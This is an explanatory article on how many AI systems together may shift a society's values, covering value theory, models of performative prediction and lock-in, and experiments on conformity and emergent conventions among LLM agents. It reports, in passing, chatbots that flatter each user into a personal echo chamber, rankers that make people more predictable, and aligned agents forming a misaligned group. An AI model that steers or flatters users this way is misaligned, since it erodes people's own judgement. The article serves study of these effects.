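# Collective value change from many interacting AI systems

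## What does it mean for many AI systems to change a society's values?

Collective value change is a change in the values or norms of a population rather than of one person. Technology has often contributed to it. Cheap contraception helped loosen the taboo on sex before marriage, and mobile phones changed how soon friends and employers expect a reply. Artificial intelligence (AI) could have similar effects, but many people use several AI systems a day, from different companies and for different purposes. Together, these systems may change what people care about without anyone intending it, even if each one does what its makers and users want.

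AI systems already reach a very large number of people. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, when Bloomberg reported the company's figures on 2 December 2026, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's figure for November 2023 was 100 million, so the number has grown twelvefold in about three years. People also use the chatbot for more purposes. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said that early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, and that over the past year they have brought it questions about health and money. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, which carried his remarks, cautions that such claims come from OpenAI itself. A weekly user may have asked only for one recipe, so the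 figures measure reach and provide little evidence of influence. They also leave out everyone whose only contact with AI is a ranked news feed or an automated check of a job application.

### Values, attitudes and norms

Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists distinguish "value" from "values". "Value" is a quality that somebody finds in an object, while "values" are the broad goals and guiding principles that people consider important. Collective value change concerns these goals and principles.

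The most influential account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) defines a value as a desirable goal that matters across situations and serves as a standard for judging actions, people and events. Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. An attitude is narrower because it is a person's evaluation of a particular thing, such as a tax or a politician. A norm is a group's shared expectation about how its members should behave, for instance that they answer messages the same day.

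Researchers who blur these distinctions can mistake a change in circumstances for a change in values. Schwartz describes a short survey by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by asking which goals their country should pursue. When other researchers replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with that of creating more jobs, the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially. More people were classed as materialists in the jobs version when unemployment was high, and in the prices version when inflation was high. Researchers studying AI can make the same mistake. People who have grown used to chatbots will probably answer questions about them differently from before, even if their values haven't changed.

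Almost everyone cares to some degree about safety, pleasure, success and other people. People and cultures differ in how they rank these values by importance, and Schwartz calls such a ranking, in which two values may tie, a system of value priorities. He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Schwartz (2022) arranges them in a circle so that neighboring values are easy to pursue in a single act and opposite values conflict.

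In this circle, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Openness to change includes self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge), while conservation includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement consists of power and achievement, and self-transcendence consists of benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). Hedonism, the tenth value, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz also divides the circle into a personal half and a social half. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly govern how people express their own interests, while the other five mainly govern how they relate to others. Studies in more than 65 countries support the distinction between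 the ten values. A later version of the theory splits them into nineteen and keeps the circle.

The circle matters for AI because actions that serve some values nearly always work against others. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it leaves less room for hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. An adviser can therefore lower the weight of loyalty in a decision by dwelling on ambition, without ever criticizing loyalty.

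People's priorities can change on two timescales. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes "value priorities", the values active in a particular judgement, which respond to context, from a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes only over years. In the paper's example, someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay. A conversation that spends most of its time on the career may influence that one decision without changing the underlying hierarchy. The decision could still have lasting results, since people who have moved do not move back when the effect of the conversation wears off.

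Any influence on people's values has limits. Schwartz traces values to inborn needs and temperament as well as to social experience. He thinks the needs restrict what a society can teach, so it must tolerate a fair amount of hedonism and stimulation, even when they are inconvenient. If he is right, a technology can reorder people's values much more easily than it can remove one.

### A town with five systems

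An invented town makes the problem easier to see. Its residents use five AI systems:

- A feed ranker orders the posts on their phones by how likely each resident is to find them interesting.
- A writing assistant helps with letters, school essays and job applications. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that produces text.
- A companion app chats with people who want company.
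- A hiring screener sorts job applications for the town's employers.
- An office agent books meetings, answers routine messages and files documents. It is an AI agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a task.

All five systems work. The posts are interesting, the letters are clear, lonely residents feel less lonely, employers like the people they hire, and the office runs on time. Suppose that ten years later the residents as a whole value achievement more and benevolence less than they used to, expect replies within the hour, and find their neighbours difficult to deal with. Suppose also that the five systems caused a good part of this. This thought experiment shows what we would have to explain, but it isn't evidence that such a change will happen.

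Each of the five systems is individually aligned, meaning that, judged alone, it does what its developer and user intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that such a judgement needs a target fixed in advance. Otherwise people can call any bad result "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes an untestable explanation for every failure. He compares this to negligence law, where courts ask what a person could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers did great harm decades later, that would not show that the system had departed from anybody's intentions.

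Some writers use "misaligned" more broadly, for any system that contributes to harmful effects on society, which makes collective harm "without any misaligned system" a contradiction. Such harm is possible under the narrower definition, and the claim is then the fairly modest one that the town could change in this way even if every system in it passed every test of its own job.

Real systems may still fail such tests. Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee in general that they will pass, and that even very rare failures add up over millions of uses. If each of 1.2 billion people had one conversation a week, a fault that occurred once in a million conversations would occur 1,200 times a week. But the town's problem is different, because the change there comes from ordinary, successful uses rather than accumulated faults. The claim also does not imply that the change is bad, that nobody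 is to blame for it, or that aligning individual systems is a waste of effort.

What counts as working "as intended" is open to dispute. Großmann points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. The town's writing assistant follows instructions perfectly, but if its users would not have endorsed a town that cares less about kindness, then on the broadest reading of "intend" it was never fully aligned. The idea of collective change without misalignment is therefore clearest when alignment means following instructions or serving immediate goals, and it weakens as alignment is defined more broadly.

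The definition also mentions only the developer and the user. The hiring screener's user is the employer. Applicants have no part in setting its target, though it may shape their habits and ambitions more than anyone else's. The people who set a target may also change it over time. Großmann uses the term performative target shift for cases in which a system's actions change the preferences or values by which people later judge it. Residents who have read the feed for ten years will rate it by tastes that it helped to form, and they may well be content with it.

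### How a technology changes morals

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six mechanisms by which a technology can change social morality, even if it only does its job. By social morality they mean what people take to be good or right and how they act on it. They do not address whether moral truth itself can change. They apply all six mechanisms to the smartphone, a useful example because its effects are familiar.

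Smartphones gave people new options, such as filming a concert and sharing it, or distracting themselves endlessly while they wait for a bus. New options raise new moral questions and take away old excuses. For example, people used to be unreachable when they were out of the house, but now they have to explain why they did not pick up.

Technology has also changed how easy or risky some decisions are. It became easier to keep in touch, and to insult a stranger under a false name. A girl in a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends, but now that most people carry cameras, she runs a greater risk of exposure. Contraception is the classic case of technology making a decision less risky. By some estimates, it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%, and beliefs about extramarital sex then changed.

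The remaining mechanisms concern relationships and perception. The phone made new relationships possible with distant people, and perhaps with the device itself. It changed the burdens within existing relationships, because others expect people who can always answer to do so. It shifted power, since citizens can film the police and governments can track citizens. It also led people to see a pleasant afternoon as something to capture, post and perhaps earn money from.

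In the invented town, the writing assistant makes it easier to write a good letter, the companion app offers a new kind of relationship, and the office agent changes how quickly colleagues expect answers. The screener shifts power towards employers, and the feed changes what residents think their neighbours are like. Each system probably works through several mechanisms at once, as the phone did.

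Danaher and Sætra do not claim that the list is complete or that any mechanism outweighs the others, and they think that ideology, institutions and material conditions matter as well. The list is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but not for predicting which way a society will move. In one of their examples, some scholars hold that washing machines and other domestic appliances freed women's time and so helped to create an expectation that they would have careers. Others reply that the machines raised standards of cleanliness and kept women washing. Danaher and Sætra do not take a side. Since even the washing machine's effect is still disputed, confident forecasts about companion apps deserve some suspicion.

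A change in one norm can also lead to changes in others. According to one analysis, after contraception made extramarital sex more acceptable, some couples had children outside marriage because their contraception failed or they didn't use it, and the stigma against doing so declined too.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, accept the six mechanisms but argue that the account leaves out the concepts that connect a mechanism to its moral result. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body going after the brain had irreversibly stopped, but this alone did not settle what doctors were permitted to do. The concept of brain death, which became more widely accepted after a Harvard committee's report in 1968, gave doctors a way to justify disconnecting such patients and retrieving their organs. Similarly, the concept of "reproductive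 autonomy" shaped how people viewed in vitro fertilisation, because campaigners and scholars could use it to defend access as a right.

They leave open how strong the claim is. On the weak version, concepts often channel moral change. On the moderate version, which they find plausible, concepts always do. For example, a general habit of replying quickly becomes a moral change only when people start to think in terms of a duty to respond. The strong version adds that the concepts themselves must change or new ones must appear. The difference affects what counts as evidence. A norm in the sense of a shared expectation can change without anyone putting it into words, and a researcher who waits for a new moral vocabulary will miss it. Concepts can also keep a morality from changing. If people go on using "friend" only for human beings, the companion app may change how they spend their evenings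 much more than it changes their idea of friendship.

### How the effects of several systems combine

Effects combine most simply through repetition, when many copies of one model act alike. A human careers adviser with a slight bias towards ambition sees a few dozen clients, and the adviser down the road may lean the other way. The town's writing assistant has the same slight bias with every resident, so there is less to cancel it out. The result may be a common shift, in which many people's values move in the same direction. This differs from convergence, in which people's values become more alike, because a whole town can come to value achievement more and remain as varied as before.

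Different systems can also act on the same people. Danaher and Sætra observe that the internet, the camera phone, social media and machine learning all put pressure on privacy, though people adopted each for its own reasons. Technologies can also have opposing effects. The car gave people the option of driving drunk, and the alcohol interlock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, takes it away. In the town, the feed might make residents more ambitious while the companion app makes them more content to stay at home. Having several brands to choose from does not guarantee such a balance. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots from three companies shifted people's value priorities in very similar directions.

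Finally, systems can act on one another. The writing assistant drafts an application and the screener ranks it. If the screener ranks applications in the assistant's style higher, applicants learn to rely on the assistant, and employers see more of that style and come to think that good applications are written that way. Neither developer designed this norm. Großmann concludes that alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole. Some researchers also fear gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence as AI replaces people's participation in the economy, culture and the state.

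An investigator would need a different method for each case. Testing a single system on many users can reveal a bias that all its copies share. To find the joint effect of a feed, a companion and an assistant, researchers have to follow the same people across all three. Neither kind of study will detect a norm that develops between an assistant and a screener unless researchers observe the two systems and their users interacting.

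## How do small influences on individuals add up across a population?

Small influences on individuals can leave a population almost unchanged or move it noticeably, depending mainly on whether the influences point in the same direction. Simple arithmetic shows why, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements of any AI system.

Suppose researchers score everyone in a population on how much they value achievement, and the scores form a bell curve with an average of 0. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. About two thirds of people then score between −1 and 1, and about 2.3% score above 2.

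### Influences that cancel and influences that don't

First, suppose that everyone moves at random, some up and some down, typically by 0.4 standard deviations. This is a large change for one person: somebody in the middle who moves up by 0.4 overtakes about 15% of the population. Yet the average of a million people moves by only about 0.0004, because the ups and downs almost cancel. (To get the typical movement of the average, divide the individual movement by the square root of the number of people, which here is 1,000.)

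Suppose instead that everyone moves up by 0.1, a pure common shift that leaves the standard deviation at 1. Hardly anyone would notice so small a change in themselves, but the changes don't cancel out, so the average rises by 0.1 however large the population is. The share of people above 2 rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more people per million.

Most real influences fall between these cases, because people share some influences and not others. If the random movements of 0.4 have a correlation of just 0.05 between any two people, the average typically moves by about 0.09, over 200 times as far as it would if the movements were independent. A school curriculum or the writing assistant in the invented town can produce such a correlation.

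Influences that cancel in the average can still spread people's scores further apart, and a researcher who tracked only the average would miss this. If the random movements don't depend on where people start, they raise the standard deviation to about 1.08. About 3.2% of people then score above 2, and as many score below −2.

### How people become more alike

Convergence requires an influence that pulls people towards a point. Suppose that an assistant recommends the same balance of values to everybody. Call that balance m, a person's score x and the strength of the pull w. The person's new score is

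x′ = (1 − w)x + wm

With w = 0.1, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards m, so differences between people shrink to nine tenths of their former size. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is multiplied by (1 − w)², or 0.81, and falls by 19%.

A pull toward m changes the average only if m differs from it. If m is 0, people become more alike but the average stays the same. If m is 1, the average rises by 0.1, the same as in the common shift, but the share of people above 2 falls because the pull also makes the most ambitious people less ambitious.

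| Influence on everyone | Average | Standard deviation | Share above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Random movement of 0.4 | about 0 | 1.08 | 3.2% |
| Common shift of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Pull of 0.1 towards m = 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3% |
| Pull of 0.1 towards m = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7% |

Most of the change also falls on people who are unlike the assistant's output. If m is 0, a person at −2 moves by 0.2, while a person at 0.1 moves by only 0.01. And m need not lie in the middle of the range of human values. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that LLMs favour common patterns in their training data, and that these patterns lean towards English-speaking, wealthier populations. If they are right, people outside those populations would have further to move.

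Ten rounds of the same pull would leave only 12% of the original variance. But jobs, illnesses, friendships and books keep creating new differences between people. If these add a variance of 0.05 each round, the total settles at about 0.26 rather than falling to zero. In simulations from *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), 100 simulated authors shared one LLM, and the diversity of their language also fell at first and then stabilised. It fell faster and settled lower when the LLM learned from the authors' changed writing.

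### Repetition and fading

People talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the effect of each conversation may fade before the next. Suppose each conversation adds s to a person's score, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect is s just after the first conversation, s + rs after the second, and s + rs + r²s after the third. As the conversations continue, it approaches s/(1 − r).

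For example, suppose one conversation shifts a user's score by s = 0.02, and 90% of the effect survives each day. A daily user's score approaches 0.2 above its starting level, ten times the effect of one conversation. For a weekly user, only 48% of the effect survives until the next conversation, so the total levels off at about 0.04. Frequency of use can therefore matter more than the strength of any single conversation, and we may learn little about heavy users from an experiment with one conversation per person.

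The formula assumes that every conversation adds the same amount, but people may stop changing their views once they have heard an argument ten times, or start to resist it. The formula also assumes that the conversations cause no permanent changes. If the daily user stops having them, only about 4% of the effect remains after a month, but any career or marriage they chose in the meantime remains.

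### Systems that change what they predict

So far, m has stayed fixed, but many AI systems are retrained on data about their users, so people and systems change each other. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the mathematics for this. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

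Their simplest example is a biased coin, which is easy to apply to the feed ranker in the invented town. Suppose that half the residents lean towards ambition and half don't. Without the ranker's influence, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would finish reading a post about somebody's career. The feed shows career posts more prominently to residents the ranker predicts will read them, which makes those residents more likely to read them. Each percentage point by which a prediction differs from 50% shifts the actual chance of reading by a fifth of a point in the same direction.

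The developer first trains the ranker on the residents' habits from before it was in use, so it predicts that 70% of the ambitious group will read the posts. Once the ranker is in use, 74% of them do. The developer retrains it to predict 74%, and reading rises to 74.8%. The figures eventually settle at 75% for the ambitious group and 25% for the other. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated conversations. Perdomo and colleagues give the stable point as μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the original lean and ε is the strength of the feedback (both 0.2 here).

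Such a model is called performatively stable, because retraining returns the same model. The ranker's predictions are now exactly right, so it would pass any accuracy test. But the ranker has widened the gap between the two groups from 40 points to 50. Here, feedback has driven the residents apart rather than shifting them all in the same direction or making them more alike.

The stable model doesn't have the lowest possible error, either. In this example, predicting 83% and 17% gives the lowest error, although actual reading would then be about 77% and 23%. These predictions are too extreme, but they make the residents' behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict. A developer who minimised this error would be training the ranker to make people more predictable, perhaps without meaning to.

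Feedback between a model and the outcomes it predicts does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may swing back and forth forever. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so every retrained model is wrong. Traffic forecasts can behave a little like this, because the recommended road will jam if every driver takes it.

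The performative target shift that Großmann describes extends this idea from outcomes to standards. Widespread use of AI might, for example, make people more willing to accept AI systems that act independently. Such systems would then get better ratings without having improved. Researchers therefore cannot tell from user satisfaction whether a system has served people's values or altered them. They would need to compare users' standards with those of similar non-users, or with the standards the users held earlier.

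*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a reason for optimism about such loops. It assumes that outcomes depend partly on the system and partly on a "stable signal" that the system cannot affect, such as the quality of a video. Hardt proves that retraining then tends to recover the ranking that the stable signal implies, even if the system's influence is far stronger. If display position accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, repeated retraining still ends up ranking videos by quality. When the feedback is so strong that predictions would grow without limit, the developer has to add a penalty that keeps them small.

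The result holds only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also gives a formula for unequal feedback, under which a lower-quality item can win. For example, a thoughtful post might have a quality of 1 and gain nothing from prominence, while an outrageous post has a quality of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5. The predictions then settle at 1 for the thoughtful post and 1.6 for the outrageous one.

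It is also unclear what could serve as a stable signal for values. The inborn needs that Schwartz describes are one candidate, since no feed can abolish them. But if the feed slowly changes what residents consider a good post, the signal changes too. In Hardt's model, the starting point of a retrained system eventually stops affecting it, and the system tracks the signal even as the signal changes. This protects people from the system's initial bias, but not from a drift in their own standards.

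### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers train LLMs on what people believe, people adopt beliefs from the LLMs, and developers train on those beliefs in turn. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly dislodge. The paper calls this result lock-in, a state in which one set of ideas or values dominates and persists while the alternatives fade. It supports the hypothesis with a formal model, a simulation and an analysis of real chats.

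In the formal model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes measurements, which contain random errors, and consults the adviser. The adviser combines everybody's estimates and broadcasts the result. People treat the adviser as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it. Someone who hears their own opinion back takes it as confirmation, becomes more confident and reports that greater confidence to the adviser. Everybody then counts the same evidence twice, then four times, and so on.

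Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence shrinks toward zero and the group finds the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only steadily, so new measurements soon count for almost nothing and the early errors become permanent. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

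This is a valid proof that sensible people can lock in a mistake without anybody lying to them, but three things limit how far it applies to society. First, it counts any final estimate that isn't exactly right as false, without showing how wrong the group will be. Second, the threshold looks easy to cross in a large population only if the weights stay the same as the population grows. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people probably trust each member of a large group less. If the adviser gave each of N − 1 people a weight of 1/(N − 1), lock-in would require people to trust the adviser more than its stated confidence warrants. Third, the model concerns a number with a true value. Nobody can measure how much a society ought to value tradition, so at most the proof suggests that values can lock in, not that the locked-in values would be mistaken.

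In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, copies of a small LLM, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, betrayed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority looked at the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people revised theirs. Another LLM placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, the group began in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics.

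The instructions explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert and the simulated people as keen to learn, with, for example, "moderately high" trust in it. They also required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which may well account for the extreme endings. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions, and no new evidence was introduced. Since all the participants were copies of one LLM, they may also have drifted towards opinions it already favoured. The simulation shows that the loop can produce convergence in conversation as well as in equations, but it gives no reason to expect people to converge at the same speed or on the same extremes.

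The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues had an LLM extract more than five million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree with general concepts near the trunk and specific ones at the tips. Two concepts count as close if a small branch contains both, and a set of messages counts as diverse if most pairs of its concepts are far apart. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

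They predicted that the diversity of users' messages would fall over time, but it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also predicted that the trend would turn suddenly downwards whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates they could study, although other measures gave weaker or contrary results for one of them. They then followed individual heavy users, controlling for language, habits and time. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main measure's result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

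The sudden turns are interesting because most causes of change other than model updates work gradually. But an update changes much more than the opinions in a model's training data. It may also make the model better at some tasks and worse at others, and so change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics in people's messages also doesn't show that their beliefs or values have narrowed, since somebody may ask a chatbot only about tax law and discuss religion with their family. The data are therefore compatible with a feedback loop but don't show one, and they are far from showing lock-in.

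### One adviser, no correction, no resistance

The formal model has a single adviser. If four assistants shared the same 100 people equally and didn't learn from one another, each group of 25 would have its own loop. Both weights would then have to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the groups could lock in different estimates. Competition helps in this way only if the assistants differ, and the experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. Several systems that retrain at once on outcomes they all influence can settle into a joint stable point, according to a survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023).

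Outside correction matters even more. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and LLM abilities that don't derive from human opinion as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are. Hardt's loops recover while theirs freeze, but the two results agree that recovery depends on whether outside evidence keeps enough weight. For repeated training on a mixture of human and generated text, Hardt proves that the model recovers the human original if the shares of fresh human text, added up over all rounds, grow without limit. In the lock-in model, the share of real evidence shrinks so fast that its sum stays finite. How much weight outside evidence keeps is partly up to the people who design the systems.

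Experience provides some evidence about factual beliefs whether or not anyone looks for it. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will eventually see a bridge fail. Experience tests values more weakly. People do find out that constant work makes them miserable, but it may take decades, and they may blame themselves rather than their values.

Real users also push back. An average shift of 0.1 could mean that everybody moved by 0.1, or that 70% of people moved by 0.2, 20% moved by 0.2 the other way, and 10% ignored the system. In the second case, people will come to disagree with each other, and their disagreement may expose the influence. WildChat also contains a hint of independence, because the diversity of topics among light users rose as they used the chatbot more. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because newcomers discover new uses and people who find the chatbot unhelpful drop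 out.

Users also influence chatbots within a conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots which adapt too readily to each user's opinions could create personal echo chambers. In the arithmetic, each person would then have their own m, close to their current views. People's views would harden without becoming more alike, which is nearly the opposite of what a common pull would do.

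### Proposed remedies for the loop

Sourati and colleagues review proposals for making the systems' output more varied, including prompts that draw on more diverse examples and training methods that preserve variety. They think the added variety may be superficial, because the original training data still constrain the output. They favour "pluralistic alignment", which means designing systems to serve people with different values instead of one typical user.

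A system can also explore deliberately by sometimes suggesting things it would not normally rank first. This gives developers evidence about what people want beyond what the system usually shows them. But random exploration does little to keep people different, because random suggestions draw unusual people back towards the middle almost as strongly as identical ones. If the assistant drew a new m at random for each person, with as much spread as the population itself, one round with w = 0.1 would still reduce the variance by 18%, compared with 19% for a single fixed m.

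Personalisation preserves more variety because the suggestions fit each person. In the simulations in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, the diversity remaining after 200 steps rose from about 0.057 without personalisation to 0.171 with the strongest form. But Qiu and colleagues object that personalising LLMs merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and an echo chamber of one can also lock in that person's views. Designers may have to compromise between pulling all users in the same direction and flattering each one.

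Society could also keep several different models in use. People who each stayed with one model would drift towards its output, so the variety among people would come to depend on the variety among models. Mixing models within one system is less promising. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a mixed group of LLMs that discussed questions did worse than its best member, and the majority usually outvoted a correct minority. Including people may work better. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which mixed networks of humans and AI balanced creativity and diversity better than networks of AI alone.

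Finally, developers can keep adding fresh human data. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human original shrinks by 10% per round, according to Hardt's formula. Recovery is much slower if developers also keep all the old generated text, which Hardt regards as common practice. If a tenth of each addition is still fresh, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. The calculation assumes the fresh data come from people the model has not influenced, and such people are becoming harder to find.

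## What happens when AI systems influence one another?

In the loops described so far, AI systems and people influenced each other, but AI agents also deal directly with one another. When the office agent in the invented town arranges a meeting, another company's agent may well answer, and the two will settle on a time, a tone and how soon each should reply.

### Why alignment does not compose

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of AI systems can be misaligned even if every system in it is aligned, just as a wall of light bricks can be heavy. Developers align a model so that they can safely deploy it among other systems, which works only if the model stays aligned when it interacts with them. If the group has to be tested separately, then aligning the model did not guarantee that the group would be aligned. Even a group that passes its own test may not stay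 aligned once it deals with customers, institutions and other groups.

The argument shows that aligning each agent doesn't guarantee an aligned group, but we need experiments to learn how often aligned agents form a misaligned one. Großmann concedes that the existing experiments define alignment in different ways, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

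### Conventions that nobody chose

A convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that a group shares, such as shaking hands. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether LLMs form conventions on their own. For each of four LLMs, they repeatedly paired 24 copies at random and had each copy pick a letter from a list of ten. Both copies won 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a group. With three of the four LLMs, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round.

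Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have had the same chance. This sometimes happened even when agents started with no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 first chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so testing an agent before it interacted with others would have found no bias. The bias developed with experience. Agents that had played M, then Q, and failed to match their partner both times went back to M in 85% of cases. Agents that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q in only 45%. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and each success with M made the next more likely.

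In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the game with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", and varied the size of the group. Running thousands of LLM agents is expensive, so they recorded how likely each of four LLMs was to pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated agents that followed those probabilities.

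Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. For example, single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents from all four models had nearly the same preferences.

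Larger groups were more predictable. With the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and virtually all with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the bias that develops during interaction determines the outcome every time. The group size at which the outcome became this predictable ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the LLM and the words. A developer who tested ten agents might therefore see mixed results and not suspect that a thousand would always settle on the same word.

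These results are more about coordination than opinion. An agent that picks "gay" to match its partner expresses no view about gay people, and Flint and colleagues stress that "collective misalignment" means a gap between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values. Each group consisted of copies of one LLM, and any agent could interact with any other.

### Following the majority

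*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied nine LLMs using 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as globalism and nationalism, but six were trivial, such as tea and coffee. In a typical run, 50 agents, all copies of one LLM, each held one of the two opinions. At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer, and exchanged no arguments.

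Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. An even split gives m = 0, and m = −0.8 means that 90% hold the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the LLM's own bias towards the first opinion. The formula fitted almost all combinations of LLM and opinion pair. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up both with one another and with an outside field.

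Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided drifts towards it. But if 90% of the others hold the second opinion, the agent picks the first only 6% of the time. Once more than about 60% of the group hold the second opinion, the majority's influence outweighs the bias towards the first. The group then settles with about 96% of its members holding the second opinion, even though each of them would be more likely to choose the first if the group were evenly split.

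A lasting consensus of this kind has two conditions. The pull of the majority must be strong enough (β > 1), and the bias must be weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The function artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, the limit for h is about 0.27. If the bias is stronger than this, the group returns to its default opinion from any starting point. Below the limit, the wrong consensus can last a very long time, although chance may eventually break it up, especially in a small group.

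More than 60% of the opinion pairs met both conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small version of Gemini and about 30% for a small version of GPT-5. When Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When 90% of them started with the second, they nearly always stayed there. But Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended up choosing renewables whatever the starting split, and agents running on a small Llama model didn't get stuck on the gender question. De Marzo and colleagues then checked the formula on 20 random pairs per LLM, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. It correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

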